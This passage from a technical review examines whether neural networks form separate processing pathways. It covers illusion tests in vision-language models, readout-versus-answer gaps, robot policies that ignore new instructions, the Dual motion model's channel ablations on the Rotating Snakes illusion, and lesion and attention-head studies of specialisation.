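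However, the correct answer was always 1, and the model may favour that digit for reasons unrelated to the line. 1 is a common number after words like these, and it can also be the first digit of 10 or 11. The openings about the topmost dot and the number five do not rule this out, because the answer to the first is 1 wherever the line points, and the second contains its own answer. A better test would use a line that hits a different dot, such as dot 6, and check whether "6" ranks highest in the middle layers. The researchers recommend that future stimuli place the correct dot in the middle of the column.

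Even if the middle layers contain the right answer, a later layer may change it. That would be one route with successive stages, as in VGG-19, where an illusion-like response appeared and disappeared within a single series of layers. For there to be parallel routes, another output would have to use the correct estimate through a path that bypasses the stage that introduces the error. The experiment also does not show whether the final answer depends on the digit in the middle layers, which can only be tested by intervening inside the network.

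Changing the prompt had little effect on the error. Naming the illusion, telling the model to ignore prior knowledge, and asking it to reason visually left the average answer between 5.1 and 5.4. The researchers also tried 390 introductions, some of which cast the model as a sniper, a poet or an octopus, or placed it in fog or zero gravity. With these, the average was no closer to the correct answer, staying between 5.5 and 6.4. The average came close to 1 only when the prompt gave the correct answer.

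This differs from Watanabe's results with the 25 classic illusions, where Sonnet almost never gave the illusion answer to a question about physical fact. One explanation is that Sonnet learned the facts about famous figures in training, whereas no model could name this one. But the models were also different, and comparing two visible lengths may be easier than extending a line across an image.

### When models answer worse than their own features allow

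Qwen is one of many models with a gap between what can be decoded from their internal features and what they answer. An early report, *Vision language models are blind* (2024), describes linear classifiers that could solve simple tasks, such as telling whether two circles overlap, using features from models that failed to state the answer. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that decoders recovered the slant of a textured surface relative to the line of sight from another Qwen model with an R² of 0.988, and interprets this as evidence that the bottleneck lies where vision meets language.

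Those results depend on trained decoders. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) mostly avoided them in *Hidden in plain sight*. They connected four vision encoders to the same language model without changing the encoders, and compared the full model's answers with a direct readout of each encoder. In the matching tasks, a point in one image corresponded to one of four labelled points in another, and the readout chose the labelled point whose features were most similar to those of the point in the first image. Only the depth task needed a trained readout.

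These are the accuracies for DINOv2, the encoder with the best readout on five of the six tasks:

| Task | Encoder readout | Full model | Full model with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points across views or lighting | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Judging which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Matching art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Finding the different 3D object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
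| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |

On several tasks the full model did no better with the image than without it. It also chose each option about as often in both cases, so its answers largely reflected the language model's bias toward certain options. An illusion might fail to affect these answers because the image itself hardly affects them.

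Fu and colleagues applied their readout to later parts of the model and found that it still worked through most of the language model's layers, so the visual information remained available there. Training a few extra vectors to improve the prompt helped only a little. According to a web summary of *Hidden in plain sight*, training the language model helped more than training the encoder or projector. It also increased the model's attention to the image.

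Even without training, the comparison is not fully matched. The researchers gave their readout the locations of the points and the right procedure for comparing them, whereas the model had to interpret the question, find the labelled points and work out how to compare them.

How well a model's answers reflect its internal information seems to depend heavily on whether it can name what it sees. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models match familiar shapes, such as stars, and random squiggles. With familiar shapes, Qwen3VL-2B scored 97.3% when it could reason in words, and an internal readout scored 100%. With squiggles, the model's best score was 29.0%, while the readout scored 74.2%. The readout came from whichever layer worked best, which probably exaggerates the gap, but this was done for both kinds of shape.

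Teaching the models arbitrary names for the squiggles narrowed the gap considerably. Training them directly on the matching task worked even better, and the models apparently did not rely on names to do it. Shahgir and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to a learned shortcut rather than a fixed limit of the models' design. A gap that training can narrow is poor evidence of a separate pathway for words. The model may have a single pathway and just not have learned to use some of the information in it.

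Veikherman and colleagues estimated how many errors are of this kind for questions about an object's colour, material or shape. They used a decoder that combined logit-lens readings from every layer to detect whether the model's activity contained both the object and the correct attribute. The decoder detected both in 84.4% of the errors made by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those made by Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

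A decoder can be wrong, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. Let μ be the share of errors in which the information is present, m the share in which the decoder finds nothing, and q the probability that it finds nothing when the information is truly absent. The errors without the information account for at least a share (1 − μ)q of cases in which the decoder finds nothing. Therefore m ≥ (1 − μ)q, and

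μ ≥ 1 − m / q.

For instance, if the decoder finds nothing in 20% of errors and q is 0.8, the information must be present in at least 75% of them. Nobody can measure q directly, so the researchers replaced it with the share of cases in which the decoder found nothing after they made the object harder to see, for example by blurring it. Some information may survive this change, so they assume this share is no larger than q, which makes the bound cautious. The lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

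In the same study, increasing the model's attention to the part of the image with the object corrected errors twice as often when the decoder had found the information as when it had not. Unlike decoding, this intervention changes the model's processing, and the result suggests that the language model can use at least some of the information it normally leaves unused.

### Robots and the missing grasping test

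A direct counterpart to the grasping experiments would show an illusion to a network that both reports an object's size and controls a gripper. A brief search found no such experiment, in a robot or in a simpler network with separate output heads for size and grip.

The closest results come from robot policies, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Some combine a vision-language model with a component that generates the movements, so in principle they could produce both words and actions. In the preprint *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), researchers kept the scene the same but changed the instruction. Each scene had usually been paired with one target object during training, and the new instruction named a different object that was visible and within reach.

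The policies mostly approached the original object instead of the newly named one. In a set of simulated tasks, a policy called π0.5 approached the new object in 13.0% of trials and the original in 86.5%. Three other policies approached the new object in less than 2% of trials. With real robots, π0.5 approached the new object in 10.8% of trials, and a policy called GR00T N1.7 did so in 4.2%.

Yet linear decoders could identify the newly named object almost perfectly from the activity of both π0.5 and GR00T. This was an easy test, because the decoders read the activity at the instruction's tokens, which include the object's name. A decoder could therefore succeed even if the policy had not connected the name with the right object in the image. In one example, attention from the name of the new target stayed on the old target.

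The policies took some account of language. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced π0.5's success rate from 98.2% to 64.9% on the same set of simulated tasks. Jiang and colleagues also applied a version of the logit lens to the predicted movements and found that they changed with the instruction, though not necessarily towards the new object. They also found that training on the robot tasks had reorganised the policy's activity more around the scene and less around the target, but they do not claim that this caused the failure.

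One route could produce all these results if the scene influences the movement more than the instruction does. The experiment also differs from the grasping test because it put the instruction in conflict with habits learned from the scene, whereas the grasping test compares two responses to the same visual property.

Such strong habits would make a grasping test hard to interpret. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that still reached for a bottle of salad dressing after the researchers had removed it, closing its gripper on empty air. The Ebbinghaus illusion would also have little effect on a movement like this, because the movement hardly depends on what the camera shows. The test would need a robot that opens its gripper wider for larger objects. People open their grip about 0.8 to 0.9 mm wider for each extra millimetre of object size. If the gripper always opens by the same amount,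 its response slope is zero and the corrected illusion effect is undefined.

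## What do the tests show in networks built with two pathways?

Researchers can use a network built with two channels to check whether responses to illusions reveal separate pathways. They can remove either channel and see whether the network's behaviour shows which one is missing. In the preprint *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this with the Dual model, which estimates motion in video, and compared it with nine other motion-estimation networks. The main test was Rotating Snakes, a still pattern that seems to turn.

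### The two channels of the Dual model

The Dual model outputs an optical flow field, which it computes in several steps. The field has an arrow for each location in the image, showing how far and in which direction that part of the image is moving.

The luminance channel takes greyscale video and applies motion filters at eight spatial scales. Each filter responds most to light and dark stripes of a certain width, drifting in a certain direction and at a certain speed. The higher-order channel takes the same video in colour and passes it through five convolutional layers, whose filters span both space and time, before applying a second set of motion filters.

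Each channel produces 256 numbers for every location on a 96 × 96 grid. The network joins the two sets and reduces the resulting 512 numbers to 256 with learned weighted sums. A recurrent stage then processes the result in six passes. On each pass, every location can use information from every other location, so scattered local motions can combine into one overall motion. After each pass, a linear layer converts the activity into a flow field.

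In *Machine Learning Modeling for Multi-order Human Visual Motion Processing*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that they used two channels because earlier research suggested that people process two kinds of motion separately. First-order motion is the movement of light and dark areas. In second-order motion, some other feature moves, such as the contrast of a texture. The filters in the luminance channel cannot detect second-order motion on their own.

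Pure second-order motion is rare in nature. Sun and colleagues suggest that animals evolved to detect it because doing so helps them follow glossy or transparent objects, whose highlights and reflections can move differently from the objects. When the researchers trained the network on videos of such objects, it learned to detect second-order motion.

### Scoring illusory rotation

Rosario and colleagues drew three versions of the Rotating Snakes illusion, in greyscale, blue–yellow and red–green. Each version had six concentric rings, with 24 repeating elements per ring. Most people see all three versions turn anticlockwise. For the control images, the researchers kept the layout and colours but changed the order of the shades within each element, which stops people from seeing rotation.

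Small eye movements help trigger the illusion in people. To imitate them, the researchers shifted the image diagonally by 15 to 120 pixels along each axis, up to three times per clip. They also tested clips in which the image stayed still or appeared suddenly.

They then compared each network's flow field with that of a disc turning anticlockwise. If Pᵢ is the network's arrow at location i and Rᵢ is the arrow for the turning disc, the score is

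ρ = Σ(Pᵢ · Rᵢ) / (‖P‖ ‖R‖),

where ‖P‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all the arrows in P. The score is 1 if the network's flow matches the rotation, whatever its overall speed, and −1 if the flow is exactly opposite. A score near 0 means that the flow has no consistent relation to the rotation.

A network can score low even if it found the rotation. The image shifts during a simulated eye movement, so a network may correctly include that shift in its flow. A uniform shift adds nothing to the numerator, because the arrows on opposite sides of a turning disc cancel out, but it increases ‖P‖ and so lowers the score. If the flow combines a perfect rotation with an equally strong shift, the score is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the shift is three times as strong as the rotation, the score is 1/√10, or about 0.32.

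### Illusory and real rotation

When the control image really rotated, nine of the ten networks produced a coherent rotation in the correct direction. The exception, a version of LiteFlowNet2 tuned for driving scenes, produced almost no flow apart from a small area of rightward motion.

Only the Dual model showed anything like the human illusion, and only in parts of the image. Most of the conventional networks produced little or no flow when the image was still, and their flow mostly followed the shift when the image shifted. The Dual model's scores for the greyscale and blue–yellow illusions were positive after small shifts, while its scores for the matching controls were near zero. Reversing the order of the shades, which makes people see clockwise rotation, also reversed the direction in the Dual model.

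The result depended heavily on how the image moved. Rosario and colleagues ran 1,000 further simulations for each colour version, with shifts of random size, direction and timing.

| Version of the illusion | Dual's score with planned shifts | Dual's score with random shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Positive after small shifts | Below zero, and not significantly different from the control |
| Blue–yellow | Positive after small shifts | Above zero, and higher than the control |
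| Red–green | Often negative | Above zero, and higher than the control |

The greyscale and red–green results both changed direction. All the random simulations used the same trained network, so they cannot show whether a separately trained copy would behave the same way. The direction of this illusion differed between the ten PredNets that Kirubeswaran and Storrs trained, so the difference between copies could be large.

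### Removing a channel

To find out which parts of the Dual model the illusion depends on, Rosario and colleagues trained new versions without one of the channels. They also trained a version with both channels but without the videos of textureless objects and the videos of glossy or transparent objects.

Two other networks, trained on the Dual model's full set of videos, served as comparisons. ME-Attention is an earlier network with a luminance channel and a recurrent stage but no higher-order channel. RAFT is a conventional flow network that matches features between two frames and repeatedly refines its estimate.

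| Network | Illusory rotation | Real rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete Dual model | Closest to human perception | Accurate |
| Dual retrained without the luminance channel | Much weaker | Accurate |
| Dual retrained without the higher-order channel | Much weaker | Accurate, with some areas of weak flow |
| Dual retrained without the two kinds of video | Largely absent | Accurate |
| ME-Attention trained on Dual's videos | Much weaker | Accurate |
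| RAFT trained on Dual's videos | Much weaker | Accurate |

Rosario and colleagues plot the scores and call the loss from removing either channel substantial. Without the luminance channel, the network mostly produced a weak rightward flow. Without the higher-order channel, the flow was nearly uniform, with pockets in the opposite direction. These flow fields show that the image shift did not lower the scores by hiding a clear rotation.

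Removing either channel makes the network lose the illusion while still estimating real motion accurately. Changing the training videos has the same effect, and RAFT, which never had the two channels, shows the same pattern. This pattern therefore does not show which channel is missing, or whether one is missing at all.

These ablations also do not show that the channels do different things, because removing one of two identical channels can have the same effect. Suppose a network has two identical channels and produces rotation only if their combined signal is greater than 1. The illusion gives a signal of 0.6 in each channel, and real rotation gives 2 in each. With both channels, the illusion's total is 1.2, so the network produces rotation. Removing either channel lowers that total to 0.6, which abolishes the illusion, but real rotation still gives 2, which is above the threshold.

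Rosario and colleagues retrained each version instead of altering the finished Dual model, so the remaining channel may have learned to do work that it does not do in the complete network. For example, the version without the luminance channel estimated motion accurately, which shows that the higher-order channel can learn to support motion estimates on its own. But the complete Dual model might not estimate motion accurately if someone silenced its luminance channel after training.

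### Two outputs from overlapping channels

The complete Dual model can produce two flow fields from the same video, one from the luminance channel alone and one from the combined channels, so researchers can compare them without retraining the model. Both flow fields can pass through the recurrent stage, and training compares both with the correct flow.

Rosario and colleagues compared these outputs using the greyscale illusion and a shift of 30 pixels. Both outputs closely matched real rotation. For the illusion, the score from the luminance channel stayed near zero even after the recurrent stage, while the score from the combined channels rose and peaked after the sixth pass. The control scores stayed near zero throughout.

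This is a dissociation between two outputs of one network, and it reflects a difference in wiring. But both outputs use the luminance channel, and the combined output also uses the higher-order channel, so their pathways are not separate. Silencing the higher-order channel would change only the combined output, whereas silencing the luminance channel would change both. The greyscale result should also be treated with caution, because the illusion did not appear in this version when the shifts were random.

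Other images might better reveal which channel is missing. Pure second-order motion should require the higher-order channel, because the luminance filters cannot detect it. An image that requires the luminance channel would be harder to find, since the version without that channel still estimated real rotation accurately. A test based only on images might therefore reveal the loss of one channel but not of the other.

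The Ouchi figure, in which a central patch seems to slide against its surroundings, provides some evidence that illusions differ in which motion channels they require. Both the Dual model and ME-Attention estimated different motions for the centre and the surroundings, although ME-Attention has no higher-order channel. Rosario and colleagues suggest that luminance-based motion may largely explain this illusion. However, the networks' flow did not always match the direction of motion that people see.

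### Branches that specialise during training

The two channels of the Dual model have different designs, but even identical branches can develop different functions. In *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021) trained networks on videos of people performing actions. The networks had to predict their later internal activity from their activity up to that point. This training needs no labels for objects or movements.

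One network had a single pathway. The other split after its first convolutional layer into two identical branches, which rejoined at the end. Each branch had half as many channels as the single pathway, so both networks had the same total number of channels.

The researchers compared both networks with recordings from five visual areas in mice watching natural films. They divided the films into blocks of 15 frames and calculated how similar a brain area's responses were for each pair of blocks. They then did the same for each layer of a network and measured how well the two sets of similarities agreed. This method, called representational similarity analysis, can compare systems with different numbers of units.

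The single-pathway network matched the more ventral areas better than the dorsal ones, and it matched the most dorsal area no better than an untrained network did. In the network with two branches, one branch was more like the ventral areas and the other more like the dorsal areas. Compared with the single-pathway network, the two-branch network matched the most dorsal area much better, the other dorsal area about equally well, and two of the three ventral areas slightly worse.

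Bakhtiari and colleagues suggest that in a single pathway, information about shape and movement competes for the same units. Recognising an object's shape requires ignoring how it moves, and vice versa. Separate branches reduce this competition. Training still matters, because networks that learned to name actions from labels matched only the ventral areas.

This network's wiring diagram shows two branches but not what each does. The branches have the same design and training objective, so small differences in their starting weights, or other chance events in training, must determine which branch takes which role. The branches rejoin at the end, so any output that uses the joined layer can draw on both.

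### When separation helps

Han and Sereno trained one network to identify objects and another to locate them. They then fixed the weights of both networks and joined them with a few shared layers, which learned to report the identities and locations of several items of clothing. The combined network was more accurate than a single-pathway network with the same number of units and took less time to train. Its advantage grew with the number of objects in the image.

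The researchers attribute this advantage partly to two unconnected pathways having fewer weights, which leaves the network less to learn from a limited set of examples. Each pathway had also learned one task before the researchers joined them, so part of the advantage may come from this staged training.

Han and Sereno suggest that separation helps when a network has to judge several different attributes. In preliminary tests, networks with two pathways did better at judging any two of identity, brightness, orientation and location. A network that only has to identify objects may need just one pathway, even if the objects are as different as faces and cars. In 1989, simulations by Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn found an advantage for two pathways only when both had enough units.

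If separation helps a network learn, training might encourage it even when the designer has not built it in. But separate pathways can carry the same information. Han and Sereno's identity network kept information about location, and their location network kept information about identity. The identity network kept more information about orientation than about location, probably because orientation was more useful for its task. Two separate pathways could also both learn to use a target's surroundings, and the same illusion could then distort both outputs.

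### Streams that exchange information

Pathways can also share an error if one sends information to the other. In the preprint *ReGraph*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a network in which this exchange plays a large part. ReGraph classifies short videos of hands acting on objects, such as pushing something from left to right.

The design imitates two types of cell that carry signals from the eye. The dorsal stream receives 12 greyscale frames, each divided into a coarse grid of 14 × 14 patches. The ventral stream receives three colour frames, each with a finer grid of 28 × 28 patches. Each stream therefore processes 2,352 patches, but the dorsal stream has more detail in time and the ventral stream has more detail in space.

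The dorsal stream starts with networks trained to estimate depth, motion and which parts of an image stand out. The ventral stream starts with a network trained to process objects. Each stream then has four more layers, and a link passes information from the dorsal stream to the ventral one. In 2023, Choi and colleagues had also built a network with two streams and retina-like inputs to explain how the dorsal and ventral pathways in human brains come to have different functions.

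| Version of ReGraph | Accuracy on 33 actions |
|---|---|
| Full network | 74.57% |
| Two streams without the link | 72.25% |
| Dorsal stream only | 71.69% |
| Two streams with the same kind of input and no link | 69.78% |
| Ventral stream only | 60.38% |

The dorsal stream alone was nearly as accurate as the two streams without the link, and adding the link improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. The full network was more accurate than two established video networks, SlowFast (66.1%) and TimeSformer (62.3%), but less accurate than a third, VideoMAE (80.4%).

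Kang and colleagues also trained linear decoders to identify actions from each layer and tested them on videos with new objects. In the full network's ventral stream, the decoders were 59.7% accurate at the second layer and 95.9% accurate at the third. Without the link, accuracy at the third layer was only 59.2%. They conclude that the ventral stream had taken this information from the dorsal stream. The 95.9% is much higher than the full network's accuracy of 74.57%, probably because the two tests used different videos. The differences between streams are therefore more informative than the percentages.

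An illusion that distorted the dorsal stream's information could therefore also affect the later ventral layers. The two streams' outputs might then show similar illusion effects, even though the designers built the streams separately.

### Resemblance to the brain

When two branches of a network resemble different brain areas, as in Bakhtiari's network, the resemblance can suggest what each branch does. But the comparison is only as clear as the division in the brain, and Bakhtiari and colleagues acknowledge that the two streams are less distinct in mice than in primates. They classified the areas partly by comparing each one's responses with those of the area they considered most ventral and the area they considered most dorsal.

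The answer can also depend on how researchers measure resemblance. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, a preprint, compared image-trained networks with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. They studied the ventral and dorsal streams and a third, lateral stream, which responds to social interactions and movement. These are the scores for AlexNet, a single-trunk image classifier:

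| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction of brain responses | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| Linear prediction, untrained AlexNet | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Sparse component alignment | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

The measures use different scales, so scores can be compared only within the same measure. AlexNet resembled the dorsal stream most on linear prediction, but the ventral stream most on the other two measures. Its lateral and dorsal scores on sparse component alignment were close to those of an untrained network.

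Marvi and colleagues introduced sparse component alignment to take account of which units respond to which images. It describes the activity as a mixture of 20 components and treats two images as alike if the same component responds most strongly to both. The other two measures largely ignore how activity is divided among units.

This matters for pathways, as the earlier example with outputs A = h₁ + h₂ and B = h₁ − h₂ shows. Both outputs depend on both units. Now suppose a second layer has units with activities

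g₁ = (h₁ + h₂) / √2 and g₂ = (h₁ − h₂) / √2.

This change only rotates the activity, so the distance between the responses to any two images is the same in both layers. A measure of similarity to the brain based on those distances would give both layers the same score. But in the second layer, output A depends only on g₁ and output B only on g₂, so the outputs use separate units. Sparse component alignment may distinguish the two layers, but it also compares activity patterns and does not test which outputs depend on them.

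A network can also resemble several brain streams without training on a separate task for each. In the preprint *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, Finzi, Margalit and colleagues report that networks trained for the behaviours associated with each stream predicted brain responses poorly. A network trained on a single objective, which also encouraged neighbouring units to respond similarly, predicted both the responses and the spatial separation of the streams.

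Some resemblances between the Dual model and the brain concern successive stages of processing rather than parallel pathways. Sun and colleagues showed the model two overlapping sets of moving stripes. In its first stage, more units responded to the direction of one set, as is common in V1. In its recurrent stage, more units responded to the direction of the combined pattern, as is common in MT, a later motion area. This similarity provides no evidence that the luminance and higher-order channels are separate.

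Resemblance to the brain can still help researchers decide which parts of a network to test. In ReGraph, Kang and colleagues found attention patterns with regular hexagonal spacing, like the firing patterns of grid cells, neurons that help to represent space. These made up 15.3% of the main patterns in the last dorsal layer and 7.2% in the last ventral layer. Removing the most grid-like patterns from the last dorsal layer reduced a decoder's accuracy on new objects from 97.4% to 89.1%, while removing the least grid-like ones reduced it only to 95.1%. This test gives stronger evidence than resemblance does that the patterns matter, but it measures what a decoder can read from the layer, not the network's own answers.

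## Do separate pathways form in networks built without them?

The branches in Bakhtiari's network took on different roles during training, but the designers had divided the network into branches before training began. In a network with a single trunk, any separation between outputs has to come from training. Researchers have looked for such separation by measuring how much each unit matters to each task, by silencing groups of units, and by clustering the network's internal activity.

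### Related and unrelated tasks

In *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*, Scholte and colleagues proposed that two tasks share more of a network's units when the tasks are more similar. Features that help with one task also help with a related one, so training can use the same units for both, but it should gradually assign different units to unrelated tasks. They expected the least sharing in the deeper layers, because early features such as edges are useful for almost any visual task.

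The test used two versions of AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Both learned from the same half a million photographs, each with a three-letter label pasted over it, and both had to identify the object's specific class from 234 options. One network also had to name the object's general class, while the other had to read the letters. Each of these extra tasks had 15 possible answers.

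To see how much a unit contributed to a task, the researchers could have set it to zero. But later layers would still treat the zero as information, and retraining the network without each unit in turn would have taken too long. Instead, they replaced the unit's weights with random values centred on the learned ones, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If p is the original probability and p′ is this average, the unit's contribution for one image is

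C = |log₂(p / (1 − p)) − log₂(p′ / (1 − p′))|.

For example, if p is 0.8 and p′ is 0.5, the odds fall from 4 to 1 and C is 2. The researchers averaged C over more than 500 images, and then over all the classes in a task. A unit with similar averages for both tasks counts as shared.

In layers 2 to 5, units contributed much more equally to both tasks in the network with related tasks than in the other network, where even the first layer was shared less than the researchers had expected. They suggest that reading the letters required little more than detecting horizontal and vertical lines, which left many early features unused for that task.

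The comparison involves only one network of each kind, and the researchers judged the sharing from colour-coded maps of the units. The method also reveals least about the layers closest to the outputs. Most units in the fully connected layers contributed little to either task because the researchers had trained the networks with dropout, which randomly silences units so that the network depends less on any one of them. The measure, C, also does not distinguish helpful units from harmful ones, since it is positive whether the random weights lower or raise the probability of the correct answer.

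The two pairs of tasks were also near the extremes of relatedness. In one pair, the network could work out the general class from the specific one, since every beagle is a dog. In the other, the letters had nothing to do with the object. Scholte and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no clear definition of how related two tasks are, which makes it hard to predict the result for pairs in between. Judging size and setting grip width seem closer to the related pair, because both depend on the size of the same target. If similarity determines how many units two tasks share, a network trained on both would probably use many of the same units for them.

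### Faces and objects in one network

We can estimate how similar two tasks are, before training one network on both, by training a separate network on each and testing how well its features work for the other. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues (2022) first trained separate networks to recognise faces or objects. Networks trained on objects did poorly with faces, and vice versa, so the features that suit one task seem to suit the other badly. In *A tale of two lexica*, Avcu, Hwang and colleagues (2023) found a similar mismatch between speech networks that map sounds to articulation and those that map sounds to meaning.

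The researchers then trained one network on both tasks. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, a later study that used the same kind of network, describes the design. The network is based on VGG16, a convolutional classifier, and learned to recognise 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. All 2,137 classes share one output layer, and the design reserves no units for faces or objects.

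After training, Dobs and colleagues ranked the units in each layer by how much the network's performance on each task fell without them. They then silenced the highest-ranked units for faces and, in a separate test, those for objects. Each lesion mainly impaired the corresponding task, which is a double dissociation within a single trunk. The separation was weak in the early layers and grew with depth, so the two tasks appear to share early features and diverge gradually.

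Networks trained on other combinations of visual categories also divided their units, but to varying degrees. Faces are therefore not the only category that can become separate. The variation fits the idea that the similarity between tasks affects how much they separate, although the tasks may also differ in other ways, such as difficulty or the number of categories.

### Separable deficits without category labels

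Networks can develop specialised units without being trained to recognise categories. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without their labels. The network learned to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph, while making each number in the output carry different information. As a result, it learned to tell each photograph from the others.

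The researchers chose units the way neuroscientists locate face areas in the brain. In each layer, they recorded every unit's responses to images of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, and used a statistical test to find units that responded most to one category. Selective units were more common and more strongly selective in deeper layers. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. The untrained network's preferences were also weaker and did not carry over to a new set of images.

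The network had not been trained to classify images, so Prince and colleagues trained a linear decoder on its second-to-last layer to identify 1,000 ImageNet categories. They then set all face-selective units throughout the network to zero and measured how the decoder's accuracy changed for each category. They repeated this for the other groups of units.

ImageNet has no category for faces, but silencing the face units impaired the recognition of several dog breeds and of objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts. Accuracy on the ten most affected categories fell by 53.2 percentage points, while silencing the scene units raised accuracy on the same categories by 2.4 points. The researchers chose the categories with one set of images and measured the effects with another, so chance in the selection cannot explain the contrast.

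The results for all 1,000 categories are more informative than those for the worst ten. The average correlation between the patterns of deficits from pairs of lesions was 0.02, and for faces and scenes it was −0.21. The patterns would have been strongly correlated if every lesion had harmed the same fragile categories. Silencing random groups of the same size did not impair some categories noticeably more than others.

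The decoder might have contributed to the separation, because the researchers had encouraged it to use few units for each category. But they report that the results also held with an ordinary decoder that could use every unit.

Prince and colleagues also looked for a link across layers by silencing only the face units in the first five layers and measuring activity in the sixth. Responses to faces fell much more than responses to other images, and equivalent tests for the other categories gave the same pattern. The researchers conclude that training had formed separable routes through the network for different kinds of content.

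They explain that this happens without category training because the units in a layer have to divide up the features that vary among more than a million photographs in order to distinguish them. Photographs of faces resemble each other in ways that set them apart from most other photographs, so features that are common in faces are useful for telling images apart, and some units come to respond to them.

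The explanation does not require faces to be common in the training images. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* describes a version of AlexNet trained on 662,619 photographs after the researchers had removed those containing faces. They could distinguish faces from objects with 86.5% accuracy using activity from its last convolutional layer, compared with 93.9% for the usual AlexNet. Features learned from other objects were therefore enough to distinguish most faces. This result concerns the information in one layer and does not show that the network had a separate route for faces.

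### Separate content is not the same as separate outputs

Like the lesion tests in the word-reading networks, these tests compared the effects of lesions on different inputs rather than on two outputs for the same image. This matters because silencing a unit can only affect images that activate it. If a unit's activity is already zero for landscape photographs, silencing it doesn't change how the network processes them.

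Prince and colleagues found that the more strongly a category activated a group of units, the more recognition of that category suffered when they silenced the group (average correlation −0.57). They treat this as evidence that strong activity indicates a unit's importance. But it also means that silencing units chosen for their responses to faces is likely to spare images without faces or similar features. The random groups had the same number of units but did not necessarily respond as strongly to any one category, so they do not rule out that the selective damage comes from how the units were chosen. The same issue affects the link across layers, because silencing the face units removes a larger share of the activity produced by a face than of that produced by a landscape.

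A network with two units shows why this kind of separation does not help with illusions. Let f be active only for faces and s only for scenes, and let the network give two outputs:

size = f + s

position = 2f + 3s.

| Image | f | s | Size | Position | Size without f | Position without f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Scene | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

Silencing unit f abolishes the size and position outputs for faces but spares them for scenes, and silencing unit s does the reverse. The network therefore has a perfect double dissociation between faces and scenes. But for any one image, size and position depend on the same unit, so an illusion that changed f would distort both.

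Scholte and colleagues' study was closer to the illusion case, because both of the network's outputs concerned the same image. But the object and the letters were still different things in that image, and the network could partly separate the tasks by responding to different features.

### Clustering queries, keys and values

Transformers give researchers another kind of component to compare. In an attention layer, the network calculates three vectors for each patch of the image: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of patch i with the key of patch j to get a weight aᵢⱼ, and then combines the values:

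oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the value of patch j and oᵢ is the result for patch i. The queries and keys therefore determine how much each patch contributes, and the values determine what it contributes.

In *Deciphering 'What' and 'Where' Visual Pathways*, Zhang, Yunis and Maire (2023) looked for a division between these components in Stable Diffusion, an image generator with many attention layers. They linked patches from many photographs into two graphs. In the first, the strength of a link depended on how well one patch's query matched another's key. In the second, it depended on how similar the patches' values were. They combined information from seven attention layers and used a form of spectral clustering to look for groups of patches with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest.

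The query–key graph tended to group patches by position, such as cars on the left or right of a street, while the value graph grouped them by content, such as people, trees or vehicles. The researchers checked this by comparing the groups with human labels and by training a linear decoder to estimate each patch's position from the clustering results.

| Measure | Query–key graph | Value graph |
|---|---|---|
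| Match to object labels, COCO-Stuff photographs | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| Match to object labels, Cityscapes street scenes | 10.9 | 16.2 |
| Match to object labels split into left and right | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Error in estimating position (lower is better) | 19.5 | 43.1 |

The division is clear but incomplete. When the decoder had only the correct object labels, its position error was 72.0, so the value graph still contained some information about location.

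Zhang and colleagues describe the two components as a "where" pathway and a "what" pathway. Their results show that the information has this structure, but not that it travels along separate causal routes. Separate routes are doubtful because each output of attention depends on both the weights and the values. For instance, if two patches have values of 10 and 2, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 9.2, whereas weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 2.8. A change to the queries or keys can therefore change the information about objects that reaches the next layer, even if the values stay the same. The next layer then computes its queries, keys and values from this combined output, so any separation within one layer does not keep the two kinds of information apart in the next.

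### Specialised heads in recent models

Most transformers split each attention layer into several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Researchers have recently altered individual heads and found that some specialise, although much of this work concerns the language part of vision-language models.

*Head Pursuit* (2025) describes interventions on attention heads in LLaVA, a vision-language model. For each of several image datasets, the researchers selected the heads whose activity at the image patches could best be rebuilt from the model's directions for relevant words. Intervening on these heads disrupted classification. Datasets with similar content, such as the two of digits or the two of satellite images, relied on overlapping heads.

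*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that the controls in these experiments used 16 or 32 random heads, with the same number from each layer as in the selected group. Interventions on the heads selected for digits also greatly reduced accuracy on traffic signs, which look quite different but often contain numbers. The two tasks therefore seem to share heads more because both require recognising numbers than because the images look alike overall. This supports the link between similar tasks and shared components.

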